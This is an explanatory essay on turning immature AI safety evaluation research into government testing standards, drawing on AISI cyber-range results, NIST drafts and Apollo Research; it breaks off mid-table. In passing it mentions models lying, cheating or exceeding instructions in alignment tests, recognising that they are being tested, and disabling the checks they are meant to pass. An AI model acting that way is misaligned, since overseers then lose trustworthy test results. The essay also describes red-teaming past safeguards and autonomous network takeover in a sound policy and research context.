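# Whether unsettled AI safety research can be turned into stable standards for government testing

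## The research, the tests and what a standard must fix

AI safety testing checks whether an advanced AI system could cause serious harm or tends to behave in ways its developer did not intend. Government institutes in several countries run such tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and many legislators want to attach obligations to the results. To do that, they need a testing standard, a document that fixes what testers measure, how they measure it, which result is acceptable and what happens next. But the researchers who supply the tests have no agreed theory of what makes such a system safe, and their methods change within months.

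People who accept that description still disagree about what to do. Some would keep everything non-binding until the science settles. Some would standardise how tests are run but not what counts as a pass. Others want fixed pass criteria now. A fourth group would have regulators judge a developer's whole safety argument, with test scores as one part of the evidence.

### Who tests, and who writes standards

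The main public bodies in this area have quite different jobs:

- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US government's AI testing centre within NIST, the national standards institute.
- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, which set it up in 2023; in its first two years or so AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems.
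- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can evaluate models itself.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the national institutes, which use it to compare methods and run joint tests.
- ISO and IEC, the two large international standards organisations, write AI standards through a joint committee (hence "ISO/IEC").
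- CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, draft the technical standards that are meant to support the AI Act.

Of these, only the AI Office enforces a law against developers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI tests under voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and spent over a year as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its present name follows President Trump's 2026 order that federal agencies use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

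### A field without a paradigm

The usual word for the state of AI safety research is pre-paradigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a mature science rests on a paradigm, an achievement that researchers accept as a model for further work, along with the concepts, methods and standards of evidence learned from it. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers who share a paradigm work on the puzzles it supplies and mostly agree on when someone has solved one. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools compete and each author has to argue for the subject's foundations. One of Kuhn's examples was electricity in the early eighteenth century, when experimenters disagreed about what electricity was, and therefore about which experiments mattered, until Franklin and his successors gave them common ground.

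A committee that writes a test method for the strength of steel can take for granted what strength is, which instruments measure it and roughly how much results may differ between laboratories. In a pre-paradigm field, the committee would have to settle those questions itself, probably by vote.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have for years used Kuhn's term "pre-paradigmatic" for their own field. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explainer connected with the research group Dovetail, applies the term to agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed systems) and to alignment more generally. There it means that researchers broadly agree on the problems they want to solve but have no generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods. Some researchers hold that nobody will solve alignment until the field reaches normal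 science, so they want to build a paradigm deliberately. Critics reply that choosing a paradigm early would narrow the problem before anyone understood it. Sceptics of Kuhn point out that his scheme has little support beyond his own case studies and that many people who use the term have not read him. The term is therefore a loose description and shouldn't be treated as a measure of how immature the field is.

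The label fits research on dangerous-capability evaluations less well. These evaluations test whether a system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking a network. Evaluators share working models of a good test. They set hacking puzzles with a hidden answer, time human experts on the same tasks for comparison, and count successes. UK AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, for others to use. Evaluators agree much less on what can be concluded from a result. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of roughly its first year of work, AISI judged the science "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a system as safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observed in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that current evaluations differ substantially in methods, purpose and terminology.

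Alignment evaluations, which test how a system tends to behave, are less settled because researchers also disagree about the property being tested. Two careful people can watch a model give a false answer and disagree about whether it was deceptive. "Pre-paradigmatic" therefore describes alignment testing well but capability testing only in part, and an argument for or against standards for one may not apply to the other.

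### The kinds of test

Automated capability tests are the cheapest. The tester asks the model a large set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by domain experts. To interpret the score, the tester compares it with human results. On AISI's questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and frontier models have scored far above the biology figure. AISI warns against basing strong claims on these tests alone, because answering questions does not resemble how a person would use the model.

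For agent tasks, the tester runs the model in a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must retrieve a string of text hidden in a target computer system. A cyber range is a longer version in which the target is an entire simulated network. The two formats can give different results. AISI found in 2026 that one open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on its ranges.

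In red-teaming, experts act as attackers. They may try to get past a model's safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring a developer adds to block harmful use) or explore what the model would do for someone with a harmful goal. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes maximal-capability evaluations, which testers run without safeguards to find the upper limit of what the model can do, from safeguard evaluations, which they run with safeguards in place. Red-teaming finds things that automated tests miss, but it is hard to repeat, and AISI notes that its red-teamers usually test each scenario only once.

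Human uplift studies are controlled trials in which one group attempts a task with the AI system and a comparison group attempts it with, for example, only web search. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. These trials come closest to measuring what a government cares about, which is how much more harm someone could do with the model than without it. But they are slow and expensive, and the tasks have to be harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones.

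An alignment evaluation puts the model in a situation where it could lie, cheat or exceed its instructions, and the tester records how often it does. One success in a capability test is enough to show that a model can break into a network, but a hundred honest answers in an alignment evaluation show rather little about how it will behave in the next situation, particularly if it recognised that it was being tested.

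These methods also differ in how long they take. AISI has described three tiers of testing, which it called a work in progress. The first consists of automated tests that take a few days to run. The standard tier involves some expert effort and takes one to two weeks. The elevated tier involves full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, and can take several weeks. A worrying result in a quicker tier triggers the next one. AISI says it is an open question whether the quick tests reliably identify the models that need the slow ones.

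### The four parts of a testing standard

Any of these tests can become the core of a standard, but a test alone is not a standard. Amina Abdu and Abigail Jacobs, two information researchers at the University of Michigan, make this point in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026). They adopt NIST's definition of a documentary standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", which experts develop and a recognised professional body typically approves and publishes. Evaluations mostly lack that history of consensus, but Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies and officials describe them in the language of standards, and so claim an authority for them that nobody has granted. Their warning about vocabulary seems right, but it leaves open whether experts could now reach that consensus, and on which parts.

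A complete testing standard has four:

- the construct, which is the property that the test is meant to measure
- the protocol, which is the full procedure: tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts, budget and scoring
- the pass criterion, also called a threshold, which is the result that separates acceptable from unacceptable systems
- the consequence, which is what the developer or the regulator must do once the result is known

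In its early lessons, AISI described a longer-term goal. It wanted to identify capabilities that indicate severe risk, attach a set of evaluations to each, define in advance which results count as above the threshold, and have those results trigger action.

Benchmarks, guidelines and laws each leave out some of the four parts. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. It lets people rank models, but it sets no passing score and no consequence for a low one. A guideline, such as NIST's draft guidance on running evaluations, recommends a practice that a developer can decline without breaching anything. A law binds everyone it covers, but legislators usually leave the technical detail to others. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. The standard provides the protocol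 and the law provides the consequence. A published standard can therefore be useful with only some of the four parts, as long as somebody supplies the rest.

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts AI testing with the work of the US road-safety agency, which crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency's engineers know they are measuring injury to the human body, and they can use the dummies as physical stand-ins for people.

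### What a regulator needs from a criterion

A researcher can use a test that is informative but a bit rough. A regulator who wants to restrict a product based on the result must meet further requirements, which come more from administrative law than from science.

Developers must know the criterion in advance. Training a frontier model takes months, and a company cannot plan for a criterion it learns only afterward. This requirement conflicts with the usual practice of evaluation researchers, who improve a test whenever they find a fault in it.

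Equal treatment means that the regulator judges two companies' models in the same way. Models respond best to different prompts and tools, so a tester who wants to see each one at its best has to tailor the setup, which is called elicitation. AISI lists how much elicitation to do for each model as an open question, because tailoring makes results harder to compare. But a uniform setup has its own bias. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics and medicine with far larger computing budgets than usual, and also drew on two of UK AISI's cyber tests. Newer models usually gained more from the extra budget, so giving every model the same small budget can make the strongest systems look safer than they are by hiding what they can do.

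The result also has to be repeatable. A second laboratory that follows the same protocol should get the same result, within a margin of error stated in the standard. AI models can give different answers to the same input, so a single run will rarely be enough.

The decision must also survive a challenge in court. American judges can set aside an agency's action as arbitrary or capricious, and courts elsewhere apply comparable tests of reasonableness or proportionality. A company's lawyers would ask why the threshold is 50% and not 40%, and what connects either number to harm. The regulator doesn't need a finished theory to answer, but it needs a better reason than that its researchers chose the number.

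### A worked example: a simulated network attack

In April 2026, AISI reported results from a range named The Last Ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, from the US developer Anthropic, was the first model to complete it. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

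No regulation depended on these numbers. Suppose that one had.

The construct would need careful wording. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. The test therefore supports a construct such as "ability to take over a weakly defended network", but not one as broad as "ability to carry out cyberattacks". Failures can also be misread. The April checkpoint did not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology (the computers that control industrial equipment). But it got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the result is weak evidence about its skill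 with industrial systems.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. With 3 successes in 10, the usual exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%; with 6 in 10, it runs from about 26% to 88%. On completions alone, the two checkpoints are statistically indistinguishable. AISI had better evidence that the newer one was stronger, since it also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester would need roughly 40 attempts with each model to have a conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% success rate and a 60% one.

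A rule would have to fix the computing budget too. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Some older models had only five runs at the full budget and fifteen at a tenth of it, which is fine for plotting a trend but would be hard to defend as equal treatment. For its shorter cyber tasks AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate the measure it tracks. AISI accepts that the cap understates what these models can do. Both choices are sensible for their purposes, but a regulator who wants to know the most a determined attacker could achieve needs the large budget, while one who wants comparable figures over several years may prefer the small one. A rule would also have to cover feedback, since the protocol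 for the cyber tests, according to McFadyen and colleagues, included telling the model whether it had completed the task.

Whether a regulator should test a model with its safeguards on or off depends on the danger being assessed. If the danger is that thieves will copy the model's parameters, the regulator should test without safeguards, because the thieves can probably remove them. To assess what ordinary customers can do after release, it should test with the safeguards on. If a standard doesn't specify which version to test, a company can choose the one that gives the more flattering result.

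A rule that refers to "Claude Mythos Preview" does not identify a single version to test, because the name covers two checkpoints. AISI notes that its estimate of the frontier can change with later iterations of the same model, even without a new release. Regulators could specify the version that the company intends to release and require a new test after further training or the addition of new tools, but someone would have to decide how large a change requires one.

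Finally, a standard must fix the threshold for success, and that choice largely determines which models cross it. In a test of a dangerous capability, the developer passes when the model stays below the threshold. If the threshold is one completion in ten attempts, the April checkpoint, the May checkpoint and GPT-5.5 all cross it. If it is completion in half of all attempts, only the May checkpoint does. If it is an average of 20 steps, the April checkpoint crosses it and Opus 4.6 does not. A rule that counts any completion also becomes stricter with each added attempt. A model with a true success rate of 30% would cross that threshold 30% of the time with one attempt, 66% with three and 97% with ten. The rule is still defensible because an attacker can try again. The data don't determine which of the three thresholds to use, and a standard would also need to specify what happens when a model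 crosses the one chosen, such as a report to the government, stronger safeguards or a delay to the release.

AISI has since moved to harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished; an infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*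 (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168, so the price of forty attempts on a range like this would not be much of an obstacle.

With results this lopsided, the sample size hardly matters, but the protocol still does. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outside machines, so they started from a better position than AISI had intended. AISI reported this, and the result remains informative about what the models can do once they are inside. But a company whose release depended on the result would have had a strong ground for appeal. In the next version, AISI plans to test starts both outside and inside the network, which will be a better protocol but also a different test from the one both models solved.

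## The case for settling the science first

AISI can change the starting point of its next network range because no law depends on the old one. People who want to settle the science first would keep it that way. They welcome research and voluntary guidance, but think that binding standards should wait until evaluation is a mature science. Their argument has four premises:

1. Researchers in a young field must be free to change what they measure and how they measure it.
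2. A binding standard penalises such changes.
3. Early tests are often wrong.
4. A wrong standard is worse than none, because it gives false assurance and is hard to withdraw.

If all four hold, governments should pay for research and hold off on rules.

### Who holds this view

The researchers who make the best case for these premises mostly don't draw the conclusion. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, comes closest. Its *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) describes three stages that most scientific and engineering fields go through. In a nascent field, people define basic terms and try out different procedures. In a maturing field, companies, academics and officials agree informally on good practice, but that agreement cannot yet support comprehensive laws. Only a mature field, with formal standards, statistical confidence estimates and defined consequences for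 each result, is "ready for law". Apollo compares the three stages to aviation at the start of the twentieth century, between about 1920 and 1950, and after about 1960. The paper describes dangerous-capability evaluation as still very young.

If a test result stops a release, the company loses a lot of money and may go to court. Apollo doubted that the evaluations of early 2024 would survive that scrutiny.

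But in the post, Apollo Research calls for more research and never asks governments to refrain from regulating. In a comment to NIST from about the same time, it asked for clear guidance and standards, which it thought would help small firms compete and spare companies the cost of refitting their products once rules arrived. The aviation comparison also fits badly with a strict policy of waiting. Apollo's timeline puts the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 in the middle stage, and the government was already licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under that law. So Apollo's cycle rules out a "comprehensive" legal regime in a young field, but probably not a narrow one.

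Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, write that a science of evaluation would need theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results, findings that hold outside the laboratory, and a habit of refining its measures over time. They contrast this with releasing benchmarks that everyone expects to be obsolete within months. They don't oppose rules, and they cite with approval the view that enforced government standards made cars safer.

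### Four schools of testing

The most direct use of Kuhn's idea is in a comment to NIST by a group led from Wichita State University. Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI*, called research on foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) "preparadigmatic" and divided the people who test them into four schools:

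- The testing, evaluation, verification and validation school comes from engineering and from measurement institutes such as NIST. Its members want to certify systems, using the methods of measurement science.
- The benchmark school comes from machine learning. Its members compile sets of tasks and rank models by their scores.
- The "evals" school grew out of cybersecurity and is the closest to the AI developers. Its members stress-test frontier models for dangerous abilities that nobody planned.
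- The cognitive school borrows from psychology. Its members treat abilities as hidden traits and estimate them from performance, so that they can predict how a system will do on tasks nobody has tried.

The schools would respond to the same result differently. When Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-network sections of AISI's Cooling Tower range, a benchmark researcher would have recorded a failure. An evals researcher would have tried better tools and prompts until the model got through or the budget ran out. A cognitive researcher would have asked which underlying ability the model lacked, and whether the range was built to measure that ability. A metrologist might have refused to certify anything until someone had defined the quantity being measured.

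The schools also differ in vocabulary. People in the evals school often use "evals" to mean adversarial testing, while other machine-learning researchers use "evaluation" more broadly. There is also some friction over credit. *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter, applauded Apollo's call for a science of evals but added comments about "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel".

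Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard this competition as natural and critical to scientific progress, and expect it to continue until the schools merge or one prevails. They also call it especially problematic for regulation, because a legislator who wants one definition of a dangerous model can be given four different ones. The case for waiting is strongest here, because a standard written now would choose one school by committee vote, and testing firms would then hire and train people in that school's methods whether or not they were the best.

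Gruetzemacher and colleagues nonetheless asked NIST to assemble a shared list of definitions and a roadmap, and asked legislators to expand the testing sector by every available means, possibly including regulatory requirements and mandatory reporting. They did not propose a moratorium. The division they drew is also less clear than it was in 2024. AISI by itself now uses question sets from the benchmark tradition, red-teaming from the evals school and comparisons with human experts. Testers can evidently combine methods without first agreeing on a theory, but they still lack a rule for deciding which method to trust when the results conflict.

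### Freedom to revise

A binding standard indirectly discourages the use of better tests, even though anyone may still invent them. A developer that has passed the required test gains no legal benefit from running a second one, and a more sensitive test may produce evidence against the developer. Independent testers face a similar incentive, because clients pay for the test that the law requires. After a few years, most of the money and trained staff could be committed to a method that researchers no longer trust.

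The size of this penalty depends on which part of the standard the law fixes. If the law specifies what to measure and leaves the testing protocol to expert guidance, researchers can replace the tasks without changing the legal question. If it specifies an exact set of tasks and a score, nearly any improvement requires changing the law. The premise therefore supports a strong case against detailed pass criteria, but a much weaker one against a general duty to test for, say, the ability to attack networks.

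Researchers also give up some of this freedom voluntarily, as AISI does when it caps the computing budget in its short cyber tasks. Some stability is useful to science, since nobody can detect a trend with an instrument that changes every month. Constructs can also evolve under regulation. Weidinger and colleagues describe how the idea of a crashworthy car expanded in Europe to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. But that revision took decades, and evaluators of frontier models may need to complete a similar one within a year.

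Some AI standards have already fallen behind the technology. ISO and IEC published their AI risk-management guidance and their AI management-system standard in 2023. By April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) had concluded that such standards mainly address narrow AI systems and largely predate general-purpose models. This supports waiting, but the paper still follows the stages in those standards, from planning through to mitigation, so the general process has remained more useful than the specific content.

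### Wrong tests and false assurance

Apollo Research had good evidence that the tests of its day were unreliable. It cited experiments in which small changes to the format of a prompt changed the accuracy of some open models by as much as 76 percentage points. It also described how the ranking of two models changed twice in December 2023 without either being retrained. Google's Gemini Ultra first beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a well-known knowledge benchmark when Google used a new prompting method. When testers instead sampled 32 answers from each model and took the majority vote, GPT-4 came out ahead. Days later Microsoft published another prompting method, with which GPT-4 narrowly passed Gemini Ultra's record.

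Those faults are old, and a few words in a prompt probably matter less when an agent works on a task for hours. Ziosi and colleagues still list sensitivity to prompting and implementation among the weaknesses of current tests, but they also list too little computing time, too few attempts and poor tools. The last three make a model look less capable than it is, so an immature test for dangerous capabilities will tend to pass models it should have flagged. Tests also sometimes overstate capability, for instance when a simulated network has no defenders.

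False assurance matters more to the case for settling the science first than unfair restrictions on companies. It would do the most harm where passing a test gives legal protection. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a bad official standard would shield the companies that followed it until officials withdrew it, and everyone who had invested in compliance would have a reason to resist the withdrawal.

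The immaturity of AI safety science is a powerful objection to certifying models as safe, but a fairly weak one to rules that create a duty to act on a clear demonstration of danger and treat a good result as settling nothing. A tester doesn't need a mature science to report that a model took over a simulated network, but does need one to report that no user, with any tools or prompts, could get the model to do it. Apollo Research recognised in its comment to NIST that when a test finds nothing, it is hard to know whether the model lacks the ability or the experiment was flawed. In practice, the two uses of testing are hard to keep separate, because people will treat a clean result as reassurance regardless of the law.

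False assurance can also arise without any standard. Weidinger and colleagues point out that companies already use benchmark scores in marketing and release decisions, and that public bodies use them in procurement. Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, reported for Time magazine that governments and companies were relying on safety tests that were far from ready. An imperfect official test should therefore be compared with the imperfect unofficial tests that people use in its absence.

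### Waiting is also a decision

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice officials face about when to act. According to its 2026 edition, acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

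The dilemma means that governments can't assume waiting is the cautious option, though it doesn't show that they should act early. Waiting allows whatever harm an imperfect rule would have prevented in the meantime, while acting early imposes a compliance burden and leads to harm from false assurance until someone corrects the rule. Waiting is the better choice if the science is close to maturity, if an early rule would catch very little, or if correcting the rule would take many years.

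AI evaluation does not look close to maturity. Aviation took roughly sixty years to pass through Apollo's three stages, and even if AI evaluation moved ten times as fast, it would need six years. The best models needed only eight months of 2026 to go from occasional success on one of AISI's ranges to reliable success on a harder one. Waiting also makes sense only if the science is catching up with the technology. If the models change faster than the tests improve, a government could wait five years and end up with less reliable tests than it had at the start.

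In the meantime, developers still decide which models to release. According to Ziosi and colleagues, frontier developers already use capability tests to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they set those thresholds themselves. Some treat crossing a threshold as a reason not to release the model, while others treat it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Developers often leave out the safety margin that would allow for errors in the test. If a government waits, the companies with the most to gain from a pass will keep applying the same immature science. Supporters of waiting can rightly answer that a company, unlike a legislature, can drop a bad threshold in a week, but it can drop a good one just as quickly.

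### Whether rules help a science to mature

The other main reply is that rules should come first, because they produce the demand and the data that a science needs. The argument about data is the stronger one. To find out whether a high score on a hacking test predicts real attacks, researchers have to compare scores with what happens after release, and companies hold most of that information. Ziosi and colleagues describe disclosure about how people use the models as limited and often voluntary. Public databases of AI incidents favour cases that attracted publicity and contain too few failures on the developers' side. Mandatory incident reporting exists mainly in the EU. Without some obligation to disclose, the field could stay immature because nobody outside the companies can check its predictions. Apollo itself asked for a government agency to collect data on how well evaluations prevent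 harm.

People who want to settle the science first can accept this without giving up much, because they could support a duty to report while still opposing pass criteria. But "no binding rules until the science is mature" is too broad, since the science may need some binding rules in order to mature.

The evidence about demand is more mixed. Weidinger and colleagues note that Model Cards, a documentation template that asks developers to report results separately for different groups of people, made that practice more common in machine learning. But researchers introduced the template as a voluntary norm. Weidinger and colleagues also credit the US Food and Drug Administration with pioneering work such as the "Poison Squad", a group of volunteers who ate suspect chemicals under observation. Those experiments began in 1902, before Congress passed its first general food and drug law, so they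 are closer to an example of public research preceding regulation. Demand can also spread the wrong methods. Ziosi and colleagues cite work suggesting that audits commissioned by developers favour fast, quantitative techniques over slower studies of how people use a system. A legal requirement to test could have the same effect on a larger scale if it rewarded whichever test was cheapest to run.

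### What would count as maturity

If the case for waiting is to be more than a case for never regulating, its supporters have to say when the wait would end. Apollo Research offers six questions that a mature field should be able to answer:

- What exactly does the evaluation measure, and do experts agree that it is a good way to measure it?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
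- Do the results hold in other conditions?
- Do repeated runs give the same result?
- Does the evaluation support a statistical guarantee, such as a bad outcome being less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use?
- How well do results on current systems predict the behaviour of future ones?

The guarantee shows why this camp cares about theory. To establish a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence by trials alone, a tester would need about 30,000 independent runs without a single bad outcome. At $168 each, the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's range, those would cost about $5 million. A frontier developer could afford that, but the result would hold only if the test runs resembled normal use. Aviation regulators set a much stricter limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight-hours, which would take some three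 billion flight-hours without a failure to confirm by trials alone. Engineers can claim to meet it because they understand how components fail and can calculate how the failures combine, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

Prediction is probably the fairest of the six tests, because outsiders can score it. AISI's wrong forecast about its Zero Energy range doesn't prove much on its own, but a field that regularly made such forecasts and got them right would have a good claim to be ready for law.

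The demand for agreement is harder to apply. Apollo doesn't name a body that would declare the field mature, and any company that wanted to avoid regulation could fund enough dissent to prevent a consensus. Some of the disagreement also isn't scientific. Ziosi and colleagues sort 39 open problems by cause and attribute only about a fifth to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. These include how to keep capability tests valid as models change, how to infer real-world effects from test results, and how much access outside assessors need. They attribute nearly half to a poor fit with established risk management, including the question of how to tie the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harm. The rest are mostly failures to carry out what experts already agree on. These proportions don't measure progress, since Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few listed problems because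 nobody understands it well enough to describe them. But the proportions suggest that even a finished science would not supply a pass criterion. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, which no experiment could determine.

Apollo's questions are also easier to answer for one test than for a whole field. A test of a narrow ability, such as taking over a weakly defended network, already does fairly well on clarity about what it measures and consistency across repeated runs, but poorly on coverage and prediction. A test for deception does badly on nearly all six questions. Supporters of waiting could therefore apply their standard of proof to each test separately, and accept a binding rule for a narrow cyber test years before they accepted one for alignment.

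## The case for standardising how tests are run and reported

The problem can also be divided by the parts of a standard rather than by the kind of test. Some officials and researchers think that experts can already agree on how to run and report a test, although nobody can yet say which tests matter most or which result should stop a release. They would standardise the protocol and the reporting rules now, and leave open the pass criterion and most of the choice of what to test.

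The case for standardising how tests are run and reported is that researchers can disagree about what a result shows but still need the same details about the test. Two researchers who disagree about whether a model was deceptive will both want to know how many times the tester prompted it, in what words, and whether the safeguards were on, as will a third trying to settle the argument. Mistakes in reporting rules also tend to do less harm than mistakes in thresholds. A useless reporting rule wastes some of the testers' time, whereas a threshold in the wrong place could allow the release of a dangerous model or keep a harmless one off the market.

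NIST used this reasoning in a 2025 outline for a general standard on AI testing, giving the fact that testing methods were still changing as a reason not to prescribe any particular one. It planned to write a "zero draft", a first text for the international standards bodies to work from, and expected to have no more say over the final standard than a typical contributor.

### What the guides ask testers to do

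NIST's most detailed attempt so far is the draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, or NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and aimed them mainly at technical staff in companies and testing firms. The agency took comments until the end of March and does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026. Princeton University researchers reviewed each practice in the draft in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) and called its structure well designed, but wanted a good deal added.

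In July 2026, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a second guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on NIST's draft and adds advice for outside testers.

Under both guides, an evaluator starts by writing down what the test is for. Comparing two models' usual performance requires a different test from finding the worst that one of them could do. The evaluator then defines the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. The Network asks for a precise definition, a statement of what the definition leaves out, and separate measurement of any component skills.

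The evaluator only then chooses a benchmark, usually an existing one, and records whether it measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts a real-world outcome. The evaluator should also check whether the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high to be told apart, and whether the model saw the questions during training. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), NIST's draft recommends canary strings, which are unique sequences of text that help a tester find out whether the test was in the training data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reported that NIST has also opened a platform that keeps its test data away from developers.

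NIST's draft has four principles for designing a test protocol: results should be comparable, the test should resemble real use, costs should stay under control, and the model should get a fair chance to perform. Comparability and a fair chance conflict whenever a tester tailors prompts to a model. The Network resolves this by separating scoring from prompting, with the same rubric and grader for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, but should stay fixed if the aim is to compare models under the same conditions.

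Tailoring the setup can also distort the result. If a tester keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises and then reports that score, it reflects the tester's knowledge of the questions as well as the model's ability. The Network recommends splitting the test items into three groups. The tester uses a handful (perhaps two to five) for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning, and keeps the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. With 100 questions, the reported result would rest on about 25, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. A simulated network like AISI's Zero Energy can't be split this way because it is a single item.

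Computing budgets show the limits of a purely procedural rule. DCOD cites an example from the NIST draft that gives an agent a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. AISI's limit for The Last Ones was 200 times as high, before any weighting. A reporting standard can make testers disclose their budgets, but a regulator still wouldn't know which budget corresponds to a real attacker.

While the test runs, the evaluator keeps the complete logs and records the model version, the settings, the exact version of the test code and the company serving the model. The company matters because the same model can have materially different abilities when different companies serve it. These records would show which of the two checkpoints named "Claude Mythos Preview" was tested. The evaluator should also read transcripts, particularly of failed or odd runs, since models sometimes find the answers online or disable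 the checks they are supposed to pass.

### What repeated runs reveal

The statistics are probably the most settled part of the procedure. NIST's draft distinguishes two sources of random variation in a score. The model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different sample of questions would have given a different average. If a benchmark has *n* questions and the tester runs each one *m* times, the variance of the average score is approximately

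B/*n* + W/(*nm*)

where B is the variance in success rates between questions and W is the average variance between attempts at the same question. Extra attempts reduce only the second term. To reduce the first, the tester needs more questions.

Suppose two models each score 50% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 50 tasks and never the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. If the tester runs each task once, the two models look the same, with a standard error of 5 points. With five runs per task, the error stays at 5 points for the first model but falls to about 2.2 for the second, and the pattern of results makes the difference obvious. If the tester counts a task as solved when any of the five runs succeeds, the first model still scores 50% but the second scores about 97%. The second model is therefore much more dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Readers can't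 see this difference from "50%" alone, so a report should also state the number of attempts and how the tester combined them. NIST describes more elaborate statistical models for such data in a separate publication, AI 800-3.

The last step in NIST's draft is to report claims with their qualifications and enough data for others to check them. NIST recommends that testers consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. It calls releasing full transcripts an "emerging" practice, and it asked commenters which of its practices were emerging and which were established. Labelling practices this way is sensible in an unsettled field, because readers can see which advice is likely to change.

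No law requires anyone to follow either guide, but companies that want federal contracts may find NIST's advice hard to refuse if agencies use it when buying AI. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, agreed to work with CAISI on testing AI tools. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that they planned "guidelines and checklists" for other agencies to adopt.

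### Where the agreement stops

The Network's guide has a narrow scope. It covers automated tests that already exist, in which software or another model grades the answers, and most of those are tests of capability. The Network excluded nearly every method that governments would need in order to assess a serious danger:

| Matter | In the Network's guide? | Other guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Yes | NIST AI 800-2 |
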